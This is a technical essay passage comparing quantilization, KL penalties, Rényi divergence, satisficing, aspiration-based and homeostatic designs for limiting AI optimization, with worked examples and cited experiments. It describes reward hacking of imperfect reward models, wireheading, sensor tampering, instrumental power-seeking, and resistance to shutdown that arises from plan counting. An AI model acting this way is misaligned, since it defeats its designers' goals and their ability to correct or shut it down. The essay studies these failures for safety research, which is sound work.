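An active inference agent could keep the guarantee by committing to a lottery over actions, or by sampling with a policy precision γ of exactly 1. With γ at 2, the deer would feed in the meadow on 86 percent of days, again over the limit.

Preferences over outcomes also leave the choice of means open. Suppose the deer can reach the orchard by a path or across a railway line, and has almost always taken the path. If C covers only where the deer feeds, the deer can start crossing the railway every day and still match C perfectly. A limit on how much likelier each action can become also limits how much likelier each outcome can become, but the reverse doesn't hold.

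### Average limits and individual limits

A KL budget, which is a fixed limit on the divergence from B, is a weaker safeguard than quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from B by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but other agents can stay within a budget of that size and be far more dangerous.

Suppose one action is disastrous and has a base probability of one in a million. The quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can take it with any probability p that satisfies

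p ln( p / 10⁻⁶ ) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p) / (1 − 10⁻⁶) ) ≤ 4.6,

and the largest such p is about 38 percent. The table shows what happens when the disaster is rarer.

| Base probability of the disaster | Most a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows | Most a KL budget of 4.6 nats allows |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 10,000 | 38% |
| One in a billion | One in 10 million | 25% |
| One in a trillion | One in 10 billion | 18% |

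The budget allows so much because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each action has become. Making the one-in-a-million action 380,000 times as likely gives a logarithm of only 12.8, which then has a weight of 38 percent in the average. Holding the disaster's probability to one in 10,000 would require a budget of about 0.00036 nats, which would leave the agent almost no room to improve on B. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that a KL penalty bounds how much a model changes, but not in which direction.

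If the reward is bounded, a KL penalty can also limit how much more likely each action becomes. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no action more than exp(β) times as likely as it is under B. At β = 4.6, this limit is about 100, the same as the quantilizer's. At β = 1,000, which is common in language-model training, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any protection.

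Developers use a method close to quantilization called best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can win only if it appears among the N, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. If N is 100, the one-in-a-million disaster again appears at most one time in 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this perhaps the most widely used method for improving a model's answers without retraining it, and cites work in which true quality suffered because the selection relied too heavily on an imperfect reward model. That is consistent with the guarantee, which weakens in proportion to N.

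*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes a model trained to maximize reward and caps each action's probability at a set multiple of its probability under a safe policy. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which loosens the cap somewhat. The method sets the multiple using data on past harms, and returns to the safe policy if no multiple keeps the estimated risk low enough. It therefore replaces the designer's guess at q with a measurement, at least for the kinds of harm that appear in the data.

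### Rewards with extreme errors

Whether an agent would use its KL budget on a disaster depends on how highly the disaster scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that are the sum of true utility and an error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under B (the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential), some strategies obtain arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from B. If the errors make the tail heavy, these strategies may be no more useful than B.

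Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under B, for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a one-in-a-billion probability. An agent that raises this probability to 1 percent adds about 15 to its average reward, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000, it gains about the same reward at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The agent can keep reducing the divergence by targeting larger errors, because the required probability falls faster than the logarithm in the divergence grows.

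A quantilizer can't do this. If it ranked actions by this error alone, with q at 0.01, it would draw from the top 1 percent and have an average error of about 7. But Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that counts against quantilizers, about an agent that takes a random action from those whose reward exceeds a threshold. When the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected true utility falls back to that of the base as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore select almost entirely for error and do about as well as B. When the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true utility has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes expected true utility grow without limit.

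It isn't clear how often rewards have tails this heavy. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high scores. A model that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from its base by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward. They couldn't rule out that their search had missed better sequences.

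Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested limits that lie between KL and the quantilizer's. Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order, α:

D_α(π ‖ B) = ln( Σ π(a)^α B(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to the actions whose probability has risen most. At infinite order, only the largest proportional increase matters, so a limit of ln(1/q) is exactly the quantilizer's limit. In the example of the one-in-a-million disaster, a limit of 4.6 nats allows the disaster up to 38 percent of the time under KL, 1 percent at order 2 and 0.025 percent at order 10.

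The formula for the best strategy changes in the same way. Zhang and colleagues show that when the limit binds, the optimum multiplies each action's base probability by

(R − t)^(1/(α−1))

if its reward R is above a threshold t, and drops the action otherwise. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, every action above the threshold gets the same increase, and the agent becomes a quantilizer. They also prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in reward finite.

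In their first experiment, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, after raising the scores to powers of up to 10 to give extreme values more influence. They measured quality with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, quality typically rose and then levelled off.

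In a second experiment, which didn't exaggerate the scores, a model searched for sequences of tokens that a reward model would overrate. Its rewards developed heavier tails under the KL penalty than under Rényi penalties. So heavy tails may appear once a model starts to exploit its reward, even if they are absent from ordinary text. But every penalty had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The higher orders therefore also imposed a stronger penalty, which could explain part of their advantage.

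### A base that only imitates people

In practice the base is usually a model trained to predict what people do, because nobody has a formula for human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using such a model as the base undermines a KL limit.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator that has learned from them gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes takes the action that people never take.

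Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, favouring simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people will act as before until some unprecedented event happens, and then pursue the reward by any means. This fits all past data and takes only a few more bits to describe than "people will act as before", so the imitator still gives it meaningful weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to a nearly optimal strategy. The switch adds a one-off amount to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, and that amount doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen.

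They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy, from which the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted silence.

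Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts. In 89 percent of comparisons it chose the base model's teacher over the agent allowed 20 nats of divergence, and in 85 percent over the agent allowed 10. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The agents therefore probably diverged from human behaviour by more than 10 nats, even when they stayed within 10 nats of the base model.

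A quantilizer with a learned base has a milder form of the same problem. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the imitator, but the imitator may do more harm than the people it imitates. If the imitator gives a dangerous switch in behaviour a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes the switch at most one time in 10,000. An agent with a KL budget of 13.9 nats could make the switch every time.

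The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose would help both. Their "pessimistic" imitator uses several plausible models of the people it learns from, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it gives no action more probability than people do. A limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues did not test one.

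### How much depends on the base?

Critics of quantilizers point out that they are roughly equivalent to perfect optimizers that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose the base distribution B generates strategies at random, so that one that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ then picks the best n-bit strategy or one at least as good. Conversely, a numbered list of 1/q random strategies contains about one from the top fraction q, and an optimizer needs about log₂(1/q) bits to give its number. People who doubt that restricting an AI's output would make it safe have the same reason to doubt quantilizers.

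How worrying this is depends on the base distribution B. Nearly all random strategies are useless, so if B were random, q would have to be tiny, and a guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times that of B would mean little. If B is human behaviour, a q of 0.01 gives the optimizer 6.6 bits, enough to pick the best of about 100 things a person might have done. If people complete a task half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can complete it every time without making any mistake more than four times as likely as it is for people.

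MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, which contains no information about which actions are safe. Even a quantilizer with a good base may not be safe enough. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every 10,000 actions, which is about once a day for a system that acts 10,000 times a day.

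Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a human trader has a one in ten chance of selling heavily on any given day, independent of other days, and ten such days in a row would crash the market. Over any ten days, the trader has a one in ten billion chance of causing a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks heavy selling highest sells heavily every day, so the crash is certain. On each day, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the trader to take any given action, but over ten days that limit multiplies to ten billion.

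The agent could quantilize over complete ten-day plans instead. The probability of the crash would then be at most one in a billion, but the agent would gain much less, since it would choose from the top tenth of whole plans rather than the top tenth of each day's actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty added to the reward. It gives an algorithm that finds the best such strategy in reasonable time. The extension assumes that costs are independent, which is false for the trader because the damage comes from the combination of actions.

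### When imitation or optimization is better

Quantilizing is worthwhile only if the gain in utility outweighs the possible increase in hidden costs. Suppose the base distribution has an average utility of 5 and its top tenth has an average of 8. If the base distribution has average hidden costs of 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 8 − 1 = 7, while imitation guarantees 4.9. If the average hidden costs are 0.5, the quantilizer guarantees only 3, while imitation guarantees 4.5.

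These figures assume that the utility function can overestimate how good an action is but never underestimate it. Carey proves that quantilization still gives the best guarantee, though a lower one, if the underestimates have a known limit. Without a limit, quantilization guarantees nothing, because the people who supplied the demonstrations may have done great hidden good with some actions and great hidden harm with others, and a quantilizer could drop the good actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case, only imitation is safe. If the hidden harm has a limit instead, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

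Carey also compared the three approaches in simulations. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, but its reward was how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers carried a penalty that the reward didn't include. The quantilizers learned by copying the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

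Agents that maximized the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee. The pinball quantilizers had only a few hundred games to learn from and could only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of building one than about the theorem.

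## Would such an agent still seek resources and control?

Some researchers see active inference as a safer foundation for AI than reward maximization. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes a system of language models that keep their beliefs and preferences in plain language. Wen regards the drive to minimize surprise as a "natural" form of risk aversion, whereas reward maximizers may exploit flaws in their reward or explore in dangerous ways.

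An agent with modest wants can still take drastic steps to satisfy them. Money, computing power and a lower chance of shutdown are useful for many different goals, so agents with little else in common may seek them. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Some argue that minimizing expected free energy over a long period leads to the same tendency, because an agent can lower its expected free energy by planning further ahead and becoming better at carrying out its plans.

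Wen also expects instrumental convergence, in which the agents may form coalitions, bargain over resources and act to preserve themselves. The paper recommends watching how obsolete agents try to survive. Its main safeguard is that agents must state such goals openly, as extensions of preferences people have given them. That protection would come from the architecture rather than from minimizing surprise, and Wen has not tested it. The deer also prefers a coin flip between its best and worst sites to a guaranteed meadow, which conflicts with the claim of natural risk aversion.

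### When enough is not quite certain

An older argument concerns agents that want only a limited amount of something. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) imagines a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips on average. It could stop once it was 90 percent sure it had made ten. A maximizer whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips might never stop, because counting them again would always make it slightly more certain that it had enough.

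Armstrong argues that the satisficer isn't safe either. A maximizer in its place would get at least as much expected utility, so a satisficer that can rewrite its own code may find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its target. A reply to the post gives the example of a satisficer that wants nine paperclips and faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. It would take the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it turned itself into a maximizer, it would expect nine and meet its target.

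This argument works only when the satisficer would otherwise fall short. Once it expects to reach its target, it has no reason either to change or to avoid changing. Others point out that it might build a maximizer to do the work for it, or make modest demands because trying to take over would provoke resistance. Its behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

### Counting goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that agents don't have to behave optimally to have this kind of tendency. In its simplest example, taken from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die at once, or go right, survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always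 survives under two, and has an even chance of surviving under the other four.

Averaged over all six, both agents survive two thirds of the time, the same rate as an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random. The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival, not from how hard the agent optimizes.

The paper proves a general version for any choice rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Active inference agents fit this description when each plan's outcome is certain, since risk is then −ln C. When outcomes are uncertain, entropy also affects their choices. But swapping the outcomes in both Q and C leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the counting argument still works for risk.

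The result concerns most ways of rearranging a goal, but a designer doesn't choose a preference distribution at random, so we can't infer from it whether a particular C favours power. The paper notes that the tendency to seek power need not be a concern if an agent's goals match human interests.

### A 99 percent chance of survival

Matching a distribution might remove the drive to seek resources and control, because the agent's ideal can fall short of certainty. Suppose C gives survival a probability of 99 percent. The table compares the agent's risk with the expected utility that a maximizer with utilities ln C would lose relative to certain survival.

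| Chance of survival | Risk | Expected utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.144 | 0.460 |
| 97% | 0.013 | 0.138 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.046 |
| 99.99% | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |
| 100% | 0.0101 | 0 |

As with the heaters, the maximizer would always accept a free improvement, whereas the risk minimizer has a reason to stop at 99 percent.

The reason is weak, however. Going from 99 percent to certain survival adds only 0.01 nats of risk. Under the softmax rule, an agent choosing between the two would still pick certain survival 49.7 percent of the time with γ at 1, and 27 percent of the time with γ at 100. If the safer plan also offered just 0.02 nats more information, the agent would prefer it outright.

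Sharper preferences give the agent even less reason to stop short of certain survival. Doubling β squares the odds of survival under C, from 99:1 to about 9,800:1. The agent then aims for a 99.99 percent chance of survival, and the penalty for certainty falls to 0.0001 nats.

The planning horizon also matters. Suppose C gives a 99 percent probability to being alive on each day, and the agent adds up the risk for every day it plans ahead. The table shows the total risk for three levels of danger.

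| Daily chance of death | One day | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 2.2 | 1,260 |
| One in 20,000 | 0.0097 | 0.7 | 470 |
| None | 0.0101 | 3.7 | 37 |

An agent that plans for a single day prefers the most dangerous of these conditions, because even then it is safer than it wants to be. If it plans for a year, it prefers to halve the danger but not remove it. If it plans for ten years, it strongly prefers perfect safety, since the greatest danger would leave it only a 69 percent chance of surviving.

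These figures support the argument that long planning horizons lead to instrumental convergence, but they don't show that the two are the same, because the result depends on what C contains. If C covered only the outcome of a task due today, the agent would have no reason to protect itself after today.

### What the preferences leave out

A preference distribution restrains an agent only in the variables it covers. A cleaning robot whose preference distribution covers only whether the floor is clean will knock over a vase if that brings the probability of a clean floor slightly closer to the preferred one. It will be equally careless with electricity, money and other people's property, unless using them affects the floor. A reward maximizer rewarded only for clean floors would ignore the same things.

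Adding the vase to C with no preference either way makes matters worse. If C treats the floor x and the vase y as independent and gives equal probability to all N possible states of the vase, then

risk for both = risk for x + ln N − H[y | x],

where H[y | x] is the average uncertainty about the vase once the state of the floor is known. With two states, intact and broken, a plan that is certain to leave the vase intact has 0.693 nats more risk than one that leaves its fate to a coin toss. That is 69 times the penalty for certain survival in the earlier example. A designer who means "it doesn't matter" has given the robot a reason to make the vase's fate unpredictable.

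The designer could instead give an intact vase a probability of 99 percent. But somebody first has to think of the vase and everything else the robot might damage or use up.

### Variety can require control

An agent that values variety also needs access to varied outcomes. Suppose a farmer plans to fence off the meadow from the earlier deer, whose preferences are 0.6 for the orchard, 0.3 for the meadow and 0.1 for the roadside. A maximizing deer always feeds in the orchard, so the fence makes no difference to it. A deer that commits to lotteries can no longer match C once the meadow is closed. Its best option is to divide its visits between the orchard and the roadside in a ratio of six to one, which has a risk of −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats. Unlike the maximizer, it therefore has a reason to stop the farmer.

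An agent that scores one plan at a time has no such reason. It may still favour actions that leave many plans open if it adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each action.

Suppose such an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and follow one of ten plans, and all eleven options have the same expected free energy. If it samples among them according to expected free energy, it stays on 91 percent of the time. With γ at 1, the expected free energy of shutdown would have to be 2.3 nats (ln 10) lower for the agent to be as likely to accept shutdown as to stay on. This resistance to shutdown comes from the number of plans and requires no preference for survival.

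### Building the limit into the goal

Other designs try to limit the goal directly. SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents, starts from the premise that advanced AI must not maximize any function of the state of the world. Its agents have "aspirations", which are constraints on the results they expect. In the simplest case, an agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, whereas a satisficer that wanted at least that much would also accept the maximum.

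The project illustrates its method with a shopping trip. An agent can walk to a market or take public transport, which arrives in time with a probability of only two thirds. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. If its target is five apples on average, it can walk, then buy two packs with a probability of two thirds and one pack otherwise. It can't reach this target by public transport alone, since even always buying two packs would yield only four apples on average.

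More generally, the agent picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would overshoot it, then randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After each step, it calculates a new target for the situation it has reached. The method works if the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals possible under any strategy.

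An agent can hit a target average and still cause a disaster. As SatisfIA points out, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could do so on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Matching a distribution has an advantage here, because if C gave extreme temperatures very little probability, the gamble would have a high risk even if its average were on target.

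In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy a total of ten apples and oranges for no more than one euro each. Their algorithm keeps the expected totals inside an acceptable region if any strategy can do so, and the computation needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. They consider the goals of active inference, which can be any probability distribution, too broad for studying many aspects of such agents, and the goals of quantilizers often too narrow.

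Usually, only a few strategies maximize a quantity, but many satisfy an aspiration. Designers can use this freedom to select strategies that change the environment less or make the agent more predictable. But the aspiration itself doesn't rule out a strategy that gathers power while pursuing five apples, so the selection criteria have to do that.

The SatisfIA project might allow an agent to minimize free energy because free energy depends on the agent's probabilities and not just on the state of the world. This exception seems too broad, because when the outcome of every plan is certain, an agent that minimizes risk is maximizing ln C, which is the kind of function the project wants to prohibit.

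*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) takes a different approach. If no option meets the agent's current aspirations, the agent lowers them until one does, but never below a fixed minimum. This gives it less reason to acquire more resources when its goal is out of reach, at least until its aspirations reach the minimum.

Roland Pihlakas has advocated homeostatic goals for AI since 2017, and *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* brings the arguments together. Such goals rule out pursuing ever more of one quantity, and having several of them should discourage the agent from perfecting one at the expense of the others. But nothing limits the effort the agent spends on control unless the resources it uses are among the quantities it regulates.

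### Do limited goals work in practice?

The newest test, in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), included a capped homeostatic reward. Agents learned to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned one reward for finishing and another for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the agent's drive, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The second reward was the reduction in drive, so it could total at most 0.75 per episode.

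Some agents also had an action that instantly reset all their needs to zero, a way of tampering with one's own reward known as wireheading. Only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

The cap should have made abandoning the task pointless. On each of 200 layouts per task, Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned more than any agent could without finishing. The best routes found with the reset available used it once or twice and then completed the task, but the agents failed to learn this. When each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every agent learned the first task again. A limit that works for an ideal planner, such as the 99 percent target for survival, may therefore fail in an agent that has to learn.

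An ideal active inference agent could also have a reason to tamper with its sensors, if its preferences are over observations. In the heating example, jamming the thermometer on "warm" has a risk of 0.105 and no ambiguity. Using a heater that works 60 percent of the time, with an accurate thermometer, has a risk of 0.311, so the agent would prefer to jam the thermometer.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow homeostatic goals by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep one or two quantities near a target, in ten runs of 100 steps per model. The models earned a point for each unit they added, but lost ten points per unit of deviation whenever a quantity was more than 10 units from its target.

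Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two, both tended to push one far past its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini let a quantity with a target of 100 climb to 10,984 above that target. On that step the model added 325 units, which earned it 325 points and a penalty of almost 110,000.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples but no failure rates, and both models are small and date from 2024. The models received the goals as instructions and feedback and were not trained on these rewards. Their failures show that describing a bounded goal to a model may not produce bounded behaviour, but they provide little evidence about an agent that plans with a homeostatic objective.

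*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses free energy as an outside check on an agent rather than as the agent's goal. The researchers simulated motorway traffic in which some cars had a "gatekeeper", a program that could override the driving system. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, looking ten steps ahead, and intervened if the estimated risk crossed a threshold. Across 1,200 simulations of each set-up, traffic became safer as more cars had gatekeepers. The cars couldn't acquire resources or disable their gatekeepers, so the experiment didn't test whether this kind of check would restrain an agent that sought power.

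Walters and colleagues also suggest that safety-critical systems should use a version of free energy that penalizes expected information gain instead of rewarding it. This would discourage exploration and favour predictable futures.
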